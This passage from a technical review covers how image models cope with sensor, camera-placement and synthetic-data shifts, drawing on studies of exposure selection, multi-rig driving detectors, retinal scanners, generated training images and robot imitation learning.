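To test Lens, the researchers built a second benchmark, ImageNet-ES-Diverse. A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the lamps, so they printed the 1,000 test pictures on banners and photographed them under six lighting conditions. They kept the same camera settings. The table gives average accuracies over 12 model configurations, which averaged 90.7% on the original pictures.

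| Choice of setting | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES-Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| Random manual setting | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Best single setting for everything | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture and model | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens beat automatic exposure by about 26 points on both benchmarks. On the prints, though, one fixed setting would have done almost as well as Lens. Most of Lens's advantage there seems to come from automatic exposure failing, and little from adapting to each scene. The fixed setting was chosen with hindsight, but a developer could look for a similar one in a calibration session.

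The last row is an upper limit that no real method can be expected to reach. It counts a picture as correct if any of the 27 photographs leads to the right answer, even by a lucky guess. This may be why it exceeds the accuracy on the originals in the screen test.

Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, which is a problem for a moving vehicle because a van at 36 km/h travels 24 metres in that time. Restricting the choice to the settings that are quickest to capture cuts this to 0.16 seconds, or 1.6 metres. For EfficientNet-B0, this restriction made no difference on the screen benchmark but lowered accuracy on the prints from 39.6% to 31.4%.

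Models can also be confident and wrong, a limitation Baek and colleagues acknowledge. In *Measurement Plasticity*, a later work from the same university group, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead select several photographs whose internal features resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and combine the model's answers on them by vote. This method reached 87.9% on the screen benchmark and 67.3% on the prints, two to three points above the best alternative that used Lens.

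Im and colleagues also took images with automatic exposure and then changed their hue, saturation and brightness digitally. On the screen benchmark, this lowered the accuracy of all seven adaptation methods they tested. Brightening a dark image in software can't restore detail that the sensor didn't record.

### Repeating the print benchmark

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested whether Lens would keep its advantage in a different set-up. They drew 20 of the 1,000 printed pictures at random, printed them again and photographed them with another camera under five light levels. At each level they took three photographs with automatic exposure and 27 with the manual settings of the original benchmark.

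Yuan and colleagues photographed 20 printed pictures in four set-ups, combining two print sizes with two framings. The small prints kept the original pixels at 600 per inch, which makes a typical picture about 2 centimetres wide. The large prints were 13 centimetres wide. For each size, they either framed the whole page or zoomed in on the picture. They then evaluated the same 12 model configurations as the Lens paper, both on their own photographs and on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures.

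| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting per picture and model | Random setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 | 19.8 |
| Small prints, whole page | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 | 31.2 |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 | 37.4 |
| Large prints, whole page | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 | 58.9 |

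On the released photographs, Lens beat automatic exposure with all 12 configurations, by 20.6 points on average. In all four new set-ups, automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points on average, though Lens still won with four or five configurations in each. On the large prints, Lens improved the results of older networks such as the ResNets by 2 to 9 points.

Twenty pictures are too few to establish that automatic exposure is better. Each configuration's score for Lens in a new set-up is based on 100 decisions, five per picture, so a different sample of pictures could easily reverse differences this small. But the choice of pictures can't explain why the 20-point lead disappeared. The pictures and models were the same in both cases, so the cause must be something about the photographs.

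Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible causes: the quality of the prints and photographs, the part of the frame that the camera used to measure brightness, the lighting, and the camera itself. The released automatic exposures look darker and blurrier than the new ones. A camera that measures a whole white page may choose an exposure that leaves a small picture on it too dark. But the new small prints were also surrounded by white paper, and automatic exposure did nearly as well on them as the best single setting. Measuring the wrong area is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation unless the two cameras measure brightness differently. Testing these ideas would require the original uncropped photographs or experiments that vary one factor at a time.

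They also photographed four real objects (scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of lighting with 288 manual settings. Average accuracy was 62.5% with automatic exposure, 51.4% with Lens and 97.9% with the best setting for each object and model. Each configuration involved 12 decisions, so one changed answer moves a score by 8.3 points. The 97.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model had 288 chances to give the right answer.

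For benchmarks of sensor shift, the effect of print size may be the most important result. Larger prints alone raised accuracy under automatic exposure from 53.9% to 86.3%, a bigger gain than Lens achieved on either released benchmark. Accuracy on photographs of prints therefore depends on the printing and framing as well as the exposure, and a method can score well by compensating for flaws in one set-up. Comparing methods in several set-ups would expose this, as would reporting print size, framing and brightness measurement. Yuan and colleagues didn't repeat the screen benchmark, so its results, including the 6.2 points gained by training on photographs, still come from a single set-up.

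The best setting for each picture was still 8 to 25 points better than automatic exposure. Better camera control may therefore still help, but Lens did not reliably find those settings. The van's firm would have to compare any such method with its own camera's automatic exposure, in its own vehicle.

### Moving to another vehicle's camera layout

Identical cameras can produce different images on two vehicles because they are mounted in different places. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) measured this effect with CamShift, a data set from the driving simulator CARLA. Each simulated scene has two sets of six cameras, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras are 50 centimetres lower and closer together. Everything else is the same, so any difference in the results comes from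 the camera layout.

They trained six detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. The table gives mean average precision in per cent on the subcompact's images.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV scenes rendered from subcompact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
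| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |

Changing from the SUV to the subcompact lowered performance by 18.5 points on average, and the average loss over both directions was 19.6 points. The loss varied greatly with the network's design. BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into a fixed grid and calculates where each cell appears in the images from the known camera positions. Moving a camera changes these calculated locations, but the grid stays the same. PETR and StreamPETR start from a set of guesses about objects and refine them in learned steps. Embacher and colleagues think these steps adapt to the camera positions during training.

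Some of the difference between vehicles comes from camera height rather than training. When each model was trained on data from its own vehicle, the subcompact still scored 3.4 points lower on average than the SUV, because other cars block more of the view from lower cameras, and more data can't make the hidden objects visible.

### Rendering the missing views

The last column of the table shows a way to reuse old recordings. For each SUV sequence, Embacher and colleagues trained a neural radiance field, a network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene and can render the scene from new positions. They checked its quality by rendering the original views, then rendered the views that a subcompact's cameras would have had. They could reuse the labels because the positions of objects were already known. Training took about 1.5 hours per scene, or roughly 1,000 hours for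 all 700 training scenes.

Rendered views reduced the average loss from 18.5 points to 7.8. The change of layout had raised the average error in locating objects by 0.34 metres, and rendered views cut that increase to 0.09 metres. The detectors with the largest losses improved the most.

BEVDet gained almost nothing, probably because of flaws in the rendering. In another experiment, it scored 24.6% on ordinary SUV images after training on rendered SUV views, compared with 44.2% after training on ordinary images. The camera positions matched, so the rendering must have caused the loss. A firm should run the same check before converting a whole data set. All the original images in CamShift come from a simulator, and real recordings may be harder to reconstruct.

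Hashimoto and colleagues ran their test on renderings of real recordings. Besides the one-metre shift described earlier, they tilted, raised and lowered the virtual cameras. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path a human driver took, and also includes two comparison models.

| Change to the cameras | Baseline | Baseline with geometric inputs | VR-Drive, trained on rendered views |
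|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Tilted 5° one way | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Tilted 10° the other way | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 m higher | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 m lower | 5.01 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Moved 1.0 m along the car | 7.10 | 6.61 | 0.72 |

The geometric inputs, which rely on estimated depth, helped with most changes of height and tilt but hardly helped when the cameras moved along the car. VR-Drive, an earlier model trained partly on views rendered from random camera positions, stayed within 0.12 metres of its usual error under all these changes. The test images were also rendered, which may have given it an advantage.

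However, the path error is a weak measure of how well a planner uses images. A planner that used only the car's own motion and no images had an error of 0.29 metres in every condition, lower than that of any model in the table. Collision rates are a slightly better measure. The planner without images would have collided in 0.19% of cases, compared with 0.06% to 0.14% for VR-Drive.

### Training on several layouts

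VR-Drive varied the camera positions around a single layout, but a manufacturer with several vehicle types needs to cover larger differences. In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) rendered the same CARLA scenes with 14 camera arrangements, or rigs, on vehicles including SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a heavy lorry. The rigs differ in the number of cameras and in their positions, angles and fields of view.

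Three of the four detectors tested failed almost completely when the field of view differed from the one in training. In the controlled comparison, the lenses' field of view changed from 65 to 90 degrees while the cameras stayed in place. Replacing a lens can therefore harm detection as much as moving a camera.

They then trained one detector, BEVFusion, on a mixture of six rigs, using only some of the scenes from each to keep the amount of data constant. They tested it on three rigs that were not in the mixture and compared its precision with that of a detector trained on the test rig itself. Precision was 71% lower on a sports car with two wide-angle cameras, 48% lower on the lorry and 38% lower on the third rig. Training on the mixture transferred better on average than training on one rig, but worse than training on the best single rig.

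With the amount of data held fixed, varying the rigs helped but left most of the problem unsolved. Adding rigs without removing scenes might help more. The detectors were also weak. BEVFusion's mean average precision averaged only 16% when the training and test rigs matched, so a stronger system may not show the same percentage losses.

Bader and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which transfers will be difficult. They pair each camera on one vehicle with a camera on the other so as to minimise the average of

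$$C_{ij}=\lambda_t\lVert t_i-t_j\rVert+\lambda_r\,d(r_i,r_j)+\lambda_f\,|f_i-f_j|,$$

where *t* is a camera's position, *r* its orientation and *f* its field of view. The final distance combines this average with a penalty for different numbers of cameras. They fitted the weights λ on small variations of one rig and then ranked transfers between other rigs. For three detectors, the rank correlation between distance and loss was 0.72 to 0.80. For the fourth it was only 0.10, although it rose to 0.59 when they fitted the weights to all four detectors together.

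The paper's conclusion that camera position matters most is doubtful, because it rests on weights that multiply quantities in different units. Leaving out the field of view, which had the smallest weight, reduced the correlation for BEVDet from 0.72 to 0.33, while leaving out position slightly raised it. The distance is more useful for deciding which vehicle to record next than for explaining why a transfer fails.

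### A new scanner in an eye clinic

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) remains one of the clearest examples of repairing a medical AI system after a sensor change. The system was trained to judge how urgently a patient needs to see an eye specialist. Its input is an optical coherence tomography scan, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. One network turns the scan into a map of tissues, and another makes the recommendation from the map alone.

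The recommendation was wrong for 5.5% of patients on the type of scanner used in training, and for 46.6% (54 of 116) on a second manufacturer's scanner. The researchers then retrained the tissue network with 152 additional labelled scans from the second scanner and left the other network unchanged. The error rate on that scanner fell to 3.4% (4 of 116). With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the system may not have been more accurate on the second scanner than on the original type, but the drop in errors is clear.

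The repair needed little data because the tissue map means the same thing whichever scanner produced the image, so only the network that turns the scan into the map had to be retrained for the new device. BEVFormer's fixed grid has a similar purpose, but it reduces the loss of accuracy instead of confining it to one replaceable part.

In the eye study, as in the brain-scan tests by Shidani and colleagues, the developers knew in advance which new device would be used and had images from it, so the study doesn't show whether a system trained on two types of scanner would work on a third.

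## Experiments that replace real images with synthetic ones

Developers who, unlike the eye researchers, have no images from the new conditions may have to make some. They can add synthetic images to real ones, train on synthetic images instead of real ones, or pretrain a model on synthetic images and then tune it on real ones. A good result for one use doesn't imply a good result for another, because synthetic images that help a network when added to real ones may make a network trained on them alone perform badly.

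Unlike a simulator, which supplies exact labels, a generative model produces images without a record of what they contain. *AI-Generated Images as Data Sources* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to obtain labels. Developers can use the requested class or layout as the label, derive outlines from the generator's internal values, or paste an object into a background at a chosen position. The first method produces wrong labels whenever the image doesn't match the request.

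### Generated images against retrieved ones

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful comparison of real and synthetic training pictures. Researchers had previously trained a CLIP-like model on pictures from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, and it did better than CLIP trained on LAION-2B, the web collection from which Stable Diffusion itself had learned. This was puzzling because a generator can't add facts that its own training data lacked. But the comparison was uneven, since only the synthetic pictures were made for the task, so Geng, Hsieh and colleagues selected real pictures for the task as well.

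For the synthetic set, a language model wrote captions for each class, such as "a close-up of a pink rose in bloom", and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated images from them. For the real set, the researchers searched LAION-2B for captions containing the class name, or for images and captions whose CLIP vectors were close to that of a class description. They removed copies of test images. In both sets, they kept the 30% of images in each class that best matched the class name, then fine-tuned a CLIP image network on each set separately.

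The five tasks were ImageNet, textures, aircraft types, car models and flowers, which Geng and colleagues chose because synthetic data had looked promising on them. They measured accuracy in two ways. Zero-shot accuracy is the tuned network's accuracy when it classifies images using the class names as text prompts. Linear probing trains a simple classifier on the vectors the network produces for the benchmark's real training images, which measures how useful those vectors are. The table gives linear-probing accuracy on aircraft in per cent.

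| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 synthetic | 68.7 |
| 250,000 synthetic | 70.7 |
| 500,000 synthetic | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

Aircraft was the best case for synthetic data, and even there it took about 33 synthetic pictures to match one retrieved picture. Of the two networks at 72%, the one trained on synthetic pictures had a zero-shot accuracy of 28.9%, compared with 39.5% for the one trained on retrieved pictures. On textures, 110,000 synthetic pictures raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but larger numbers lowered it again. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, synthetic pictures sometimes reduced zero-shot accuracy. Retrieved pictures did at least as well as the same number of synthetic ones on every task, and never reduced accuracy.

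When the researchers added the synthetic pictures to the 139,000 retrieved aircraft pictures, accuracy dropped significantly below that of the retrieved pictures alone. Two earlier versions of Stable Diffusion also did worse than retrieval.

Geng and colleagues identify two causes. One is artefacts, small flaws such as blurred edges that the generator leaves in its pictures. The other is errors of content. For example, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number of engines or wheels. To separate the two causes, the researchers added noise of adjustable strength to retrieved pictures and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. This adds the generator's artefacts but leaves the content mostly intact.

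Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft. On ImageNet it made little difference until the strength reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because the objects are still easy to recognise when slightly blurred. At 0.5, the treated aircraft pictures had heavy artefacts but correct engines, and they were still significantly better for training than fully synthetic ones. Artefacts therefore explain part of the gap between real and synthetic pictures, and content explains much of the rest. Treated aircraft pictures remained better than synthetic ones even at strengths that damaged the engines, perhaps because they kept the composition of real photographs.

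The authors list several limits. They tuned only CLIP networks, and Stable Diffusion was the only modern generator whose training data they could search. They measured accuracy but not robustness or fairness. This last limit is the most serious for distribution shift, because training on retrieved photographs could give higher accuracy on a standard test without preparing a model any better for unfamiliar conditions.

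Retrieval also works only if suitable pictures exist and developers can access them. A search of two billion pictures yielded only 139,000 of named aircraft after filtering. A search for pedestrians on unlit country lanes, photographed through a dirty lens, would probably yield very few. Geng and colleagues suggest using generators for such combinations, which are rare or absent in the original collection. They also suggest using synthetic data where privacy rules or ownership prevent access to the original pictures. The van's firm should still search first, because a real picture of a foggy street costs little if someone has already taken it.

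### Better-looking generators

Image generators make far more convincing pictures now than when Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, but these pictures are not necessarily better training data. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They used each generator to make 500 pictures of each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained classifiers on these pictures alone, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, newer generators tended to produce less accurate classifiers. Generators that followed prompts more faithfully were generally worse sources of training data.

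Texture explains part of the gap between synthetic and real training data. The gap narrowed when the researchers converted all pictures to depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture. The gap was much wider for a classifier that could only look at patches of 9 × 9 pixels, because fine detail in the synthetic images had deteriorated more than overall structure.

The other problem is a lack of variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density, which is high when many generated pictures lie close to real ones, and coverage, the share of real pictures that have at least one generated picture nearby. If a generator always draws a dog in the centre of the frame in soft afternoon light, each picture may be flawless and density high, but coverage is low because most real photographs of dogs have no generated counterpart. Newer generators tended to produce this kind of narrow, attractive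 output.

Detailed captions improved the results, which suggests that part of the decline comes from giving short prompts to generators that need long ones. But the researchers made those captions from the real training images, and they acknowledge that a developer without real images couldn't do this.

*MONET* (2026), which introduces a large dataset of captioned images, shows a similar loss of variety when the model being trained is an image generator. Six generators were trained on ImageNet images mixed with synthetic ones, with the synthetic share ranging from 0 to 100%. Synthetic images improved the match between text and image. However, training on synthetic images alone lowered a diversity score from 0.59 to 0.47, and including 25% real images recovered much of the loss. The experiment covered a single round of training, not the repeated rounds that lead to model collapse.

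For a developer who wants protection against rare conditions, low coverage is a worse fault than visible artefacts. A thousand flawless images of wet, neon-lit streets at night would not prepare the van any better for an unlit lane.

### Changing the synthetic share

The theory of biased synthetic data predicts that adding a limited amount helps but adding too much does harm. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, tested this on a deliberate shift. They had 360 training photographs of military vehicles without camouflage and wanted to recognise the same types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which changes a vehicle's surface pattern but leaves its outline visible. Two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev, added camouflage to the training photographs from written instructions. For comparison,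 the researchers drew plain black bars across the photographs. The table gives mean average precision in per cent on real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

| Synthetic share of training | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux | 56.8 | 61.4 | 55.5 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Qwen | 56.8 | 69.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 54.9 |
| Qwen, tuned on real camouflage | 56.8 | 67.5 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 60.5 |
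| Black bars | 56.8 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 | 54.7 |

Both editing models gave the best results when synthetic images made up 25% of the data, and results generally got worse beyond 25 to 50%. At 25%, accuracy on vehicles without camouflage stayed about the same.

When the detector was trained on Flux pictures alone, its precision on vehicles without camouflage also fell, from 86.6% to 28.4%. Training only on photographs with black bars gave 77.0%. The bars look unrealistic, but the rest of each photograph is unedited. Stein and colleagues conclude that the detector had learned to rely on traces of the editing, which real photographs lack. This is plausible, but they couldn't identify the traces. Blurring the edited pictures or passing them through a second generator brought no consistent improvement. The paper reports that removing the roughly 10% of pictures with obvious faults had no meaningful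 effect either, but its figures for Flux alone are hard to reconcile. After filtering, precision rose from 32.9% to 50.0% on foliage and from 32.2% to 59.7% on netting, yet fell from 30.0% to 27.0% overall.

The best share of synthetic images was very different for rendered plants. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting*, Darvishpour, Cieslak and Runions (2026) trained a network to count the branches of canola plants. They used 400 real training images and synthetic images from a plant-growth simulator, which provided exact branch counts. With real images alone, the network's average error was 1.069 branches. The best of the thirty ratios was seven synthetic images per real one, which reduced the error to 0.988. Ratios from 5 to 22 helped, but higher ratios made the network less accurate than training on real images alone.

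They then fixed the ratio at 45, well inside the harmful range, and changed only how often each branch count occurred in the synthetic images.

| Synthetic images per real image | Branch counts in the synthetic images | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.069 |
| 7 | As the plant simulator produces them | 0.988 |
| 45 | All counts equally common | 1.700 |
| 45 | As in the real images | 0.942 |
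| 45 | As in the real images, smoothed | 0.912 |
| 90 | 90% of the way from equal to real | 1.211 |

With suitable branch counts, 45 synthetic images per real one did better than seven had done before. Much of the harm beyond a ratio of 22 therefore probably came from the wrong mix of labels, a label shift that the developers had introduced themselves. The last row shows that the ratio still matters when the labels match well. Smoothing moves some weight from common counts to neighbouring rare ones, which may be why it did slightly better than an exact copy of the real distribution.

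The smallest differences in the table mean little, because copying the real counts gave 0.942 in one experiment and 0.955 in another. The researchers also computed the real distribution from all 788 real images, including the 288 test images, so the matched versions had a small unfair advantage. A firm preparing for a new domain wouldn't know the proportions there so precisely.

### Why no ratio works everywhere

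The best settings, a quarter synthetic for vehicles and seven to one for plants, are even further apart than they appear, because they measure different things. The vehicle experiment always used 1,080 synthetic (edited) pictures and repeated the 360 real ones to set the share. At the best setting, each real picture appeared nine times as often as each synthetic one, so the synthetic pictures had only a quarter of the training weight even though they outnumbered the real ones three to one. In the plant experiment, seven synthetic images per real image correspond to a synthetic weight of 87.5%. A developer who copies "25% synthetic" and "seven to one" may be copying two unrelated settings.

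Even in the same units, the best share of synthetic images depends on the project. It is lower with a poorer generator, as the theory predicts. At a share of 50%, Flux was already slightly worse than no synthetic data, while Qwen still helped. The best share also depends on the conditions of use. The tuned version of Qwen did best on multi-spectral camouflage at 50% synthetic, with a precision of 79.8%, but on all camouflage together it did better at 25% than at 50%.

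The van's firm would have to try several weights and compare the results on real pictures from the conditions it cares about. Stein and colleagues chose among their trained detectors by precision on ordinary vehicles, and they admit that this was a poor way to find the best one for camouflage.

### Realistic or random scenes

Developers who build simulated scenes have to choose between imitating the real site and varying everything. Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025), in *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, compared three styles of synthetic scene for training a detector to find pallets in a warehouse. Realistic scenes had plausible textures, lighting and clutter. Half-realistic scenes mixed these with odd textures and coloured lights. Random scenes included pallets covered in patterns such as animal fur, placed among wheelchairs and television sets. Each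 style had 500 rendered images, and the real training set had 160 photographs.

The researchers trained detectors on synthetic images alone, on a mix of synthetic and real images, and on synthetic images followed by tuning on real ones. On familiar pallets, the best detector trained on synthetic images alone outperformed only a detector trained on 16 real photographs. Adding synthetic images to real ones helped most when there were just 16 real ones, and pretraining on synthetic images usually worked a little better than mixing them with real ones.

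Random scenes helped most on unfamiliar pallets, which had other colours and orientations or were partly hidden, but did little for familiar ones. Half-realistic scenes had the opposite effect, and realistic scenes were mostly in between. This fits the idea behind domain randomisation, but the evidence is weak. Each of the two test sets had only 20 photographs from a single site. The researchers repeated training ten times, which shows how much results vary by chance in training but not how much they depend on the photographs used. They describe the differences as modest and sometimes within the variation between runs.

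Hofmeijer and colleagues also report that in several studies, adding variation improved transfer to real images more than adding realism did. This is compatible with the vehicle experiment, where realistic foliage from Qwen beat black bars by 15.6 points, if realism matters mainly for the thing that changes. The detector had to cope with foliage, and bars imitate only how it hides part of the vehicle. Qwen drew multi-spectral camouflage badly, and there its pictures were no better than bars. Both gave lower precision than using no synthetic data. After the researchers tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures showing such camouflage, precision rose from 70.9% to 76.5%, just above the 75.4% without synthetic data.

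For the van, this suggests spending effort on how headlamps light a dark coat and letting the colours of houses vary at random.

Hofmeijer and colleagues also discuss why even a few real images often improve a detector trained on synthetic ones, a question they consider open. Real images may stop the network from relying on features that exist only in synthetic ones. They also cite evidence that networks trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple patterns into objects. A few real images might be enough to correct those layers, whereas relearning edges and textures would take far more.

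### Where synthetic images did better

Synthetic images have beaten real ones in some tasks. In *SynGallery*, Bartkowiak, Markil and colleagues (2026) wanted to recognise paintings in photographs taken by visitors to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The museum's catalogue photographs are clean and frontal, but visitors stand to one side, and their pictures include frames, reflections and gallery lighting. The researchers placed catalogue pictures of 4,898 paintings on the walls of simulated rooms, with random frames, lights and wall colours, and rendered each painting from five directions. From the most oblique direction, 60 degrees to one side, a painting appears about half as wide as from the front.

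Researchers trained one network on 12,403 catalogue photographs and another on the same number of renders. On visitors' photographs, the network trained on renders scored 73.5 and the one trained on catalogue photographs scored 67.2, on a scale up to 100 that rewards correct answers given with high confidence. This test had only 148 photographs, but adding renders to nearly 400,000 real images also raised the score on the full benchmark from 36.0 to 38.5.

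Most of the gain came from varied viewpoints rather than realism. Rendering only the frontal view removed most of the benefit, and another image network measured the renders as no closer to visitors' photographs than the catalogue pictures were. Adding blur, sensor noise and compression made the results worse, although camera effects had helped Carlson and colleagues' car detectors, so whether to simulate them also depends on the task. The real photographs were a weak baseline because they all lacked the variation that the test required. A few thousand visitors' photographs might have worked better than either the renders or the catalogue pictures, but nobody had collected them.

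Training on real images first and then tuning on renders alone gave the best result on the full benchmark, 39.0. The opposite order had worked for pallets. The renders had the oblique views of the museum test, while the real pallet photographs came from the same warehouse as the pallet test. It may be best to train last on whichever data resemble the conditions of use in the respect that matters.

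Brain scans offer a stronger case of training without real images. *SynthSeg* (2023), by Billot and colleagues, outlines brain structures in scans. For each training example, the program takes a map that labels the structure at every point of a brain and bends it slightly. It then gives each structure a random brightness, adds noise, blur and uneven illumination, and sets a random resolution. Many of the resulting images look unlike any scan a hospital would produce. A network trained on such varied contrasts has to rely on shape and position instead of brightness. The researchers tested it on 5,000 real scans of six types, including CT, and it generalised better than networks trained on real scans. The maps came from real people, so the training data still contained real anatomy.

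In face analysis, realism can work too, if developers can afford it. For *Fake It Till You Make It* (2021), Wood and colleagues at Microsoft rendered 100,000 faces from a detailed 3D model with a large library of hair, clothing and skin textures. Networks trained on these images located facial features and outlined parts of the face about as accurately as networks trained on real photographs. Human annotators and the 3D model follow slightly different conventions, for instance about where a jawline runs, so the project still used some real labels to train a small extra network to convert one convention into the other.

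*Depth Anything V2* (2024), a system that estimates the distance to every point in a picture, uses both synthetic and real images in training. Real depth measurements are often wrong for glass, mirrors and thin objects such as chair legs, whereas a renderer computes every distance exactly. The developers therefore trained a large network on about 595,000 synthetic images and used it to label 62 million real pictures, which covered a wider variety of scenes. They then trained smaller networks on the labelled real pictures.

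Generators can also help when they receive varied instructions. In *Understanding Trade-offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data*, Trabucco, Wani and colleagues (2025) trained detectors for 80 kinds of object on small sets of real images, adding ten generated images for each real one and giving real and generated images equal weight. Some generated images followed only a written description of a real image, while others also followed its outlines. Descriptions alone usually worked better when the descriptions and outlines came from the few real training images. When they came from a larger pool of real images, using both worked better and raised mean average precision by 34% on average, and by up to 177%, relative to real data alone. The gains were largest for the objects the detector had performed worst on.

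The comparison favours synthetic data because the detectors trained only on real data never received the additional pictures in that larger pool, although someone had already collected them. The published comparison doesn't include the equivalent of the retrieval test, which would have been to label those pictures and train on them directly. The result supports using varied instructions, but a firm with few pictures would still need a source for those instructions.

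### Conditions behind the successes

In most of these successes, the process that made the image also supplied the correct label, as with the brain maps and rendered distances. The labels on generated pictures of aircraft were not guaranteed to be correct, because the generator could draw the wrong engines for the named aircraft. In the successful cases, the developers could also describe the variation that mattered, such as viewing angle or scan contrast. Real labels were scarce, inaccurate or from the wrong conditions, so the synthetic images did not have to be very good to improve on them.

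These conditions are a pattern found in hindsight, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. Meeting them also does not guarantee success. The pallet renders had exact labels and plenty of variation, yet they failed to replace 160 real photographs of the same warehouse. The set of 500 renders may have been too small, or the real photographs may have been too similar to the familiar test pictures for any synthetic set to compete.

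The van's missing night scenes only partly meet the conditions. A renderer can label every pedestrian exactly, and the firm has almost no real night pictures. But wet roads, headlamp glare and the movements of people in the dark are much harder to model than a painting on a wall. The firm could reasonably add rendered scenes to its few real night recordings, but it should keep some of those recordings out of training to check whether the rendered scenes help.

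## Experiments with robots, game agents and language models

A robot, a game-playing agent or driving software chooses actions that change the input it receives next, so some of the distribution shift comes from the model's own behaviour. This differs from image classification, where a mistake doesn't affect which image the classifier receives next.

Suppose the van's firm trains a steering policy by imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. The drivers kept to the middle of the lane, so nearly all the images show the road from there. If the policy errs once and the van drifts towards the kerb, the camera shows a view that hardly occurs in the data, and further errors become more likely. In the worst case the policy never recovers from its first mistake. If its error rate on familiar inputs is ε per step, the expected number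 of wrong steps out of *T* is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

A classifier with an error rate of 0.1% makes 0.3 mistakes on average in 300 images. A steering policy with the same error rate could spend about 41 of 300 steps off course.

Demonstrations that include a disturbance and a recovery should therefore help. *HyperSim* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a robot that moves an object from a deep bin to a neighbouring one. In some of the simulated demonstrations, the program suddenly moved the object as the gripper approached, so the data included the robot's correction. A person then moved the object in the same way in trials with the real robot. The policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded at the first attempt in 60% of trials, compared with 25% for a policy trained without such disturbances. Making the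 simulated images photorealistic as well brought no further gain in this test.

### Environments, objects and demonstrations

A developer with a fixed budget can record many demonstrations in one place or a few in each of many places. Lin and colleagues compared these options in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), using more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials on real robots. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper. In one task, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In another, it places a computer mouse facing forward on a mouse pad.

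For each task the researchers made three collections: 32 objects in one environment, one object in 32 environments, and 32 environments with a different object in each. They recorded 120 demonstrations per object or environment. They then trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these, using varying fractions of the demonstrations, and tested the policies with new objects or in new environments. Testers scored each step of the task, and the researchers scaled the scores so that a perfect performance gets 1. To limit the testers' bias, the researchers picked the policy for each trial at random.

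If *S* is the score and *X* the number of training objects, environments or pairs of the two, the distance from a perfect score roughly follows a power law:

$$1-S\approx\beta X^{-\alpha}.$$

With eight training objects, policies for both tasks scored above 0.8 on new objects, and with 32 they scored above 0.9. New environments were harder than new objects. For the mouse task, the fitted law predicts that a score of 0.99 in new environments with new objects would take 1,191 environment-object pairs. A policy trained on 32 pairs scored 0.933, so the law implies that quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves the gap to a perfect score. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the data, which has six points per fitted line and a maximum of 32 pairs.

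Performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per environment-object pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. Recording several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments but made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one new object in each and 50 demonstrations of it.

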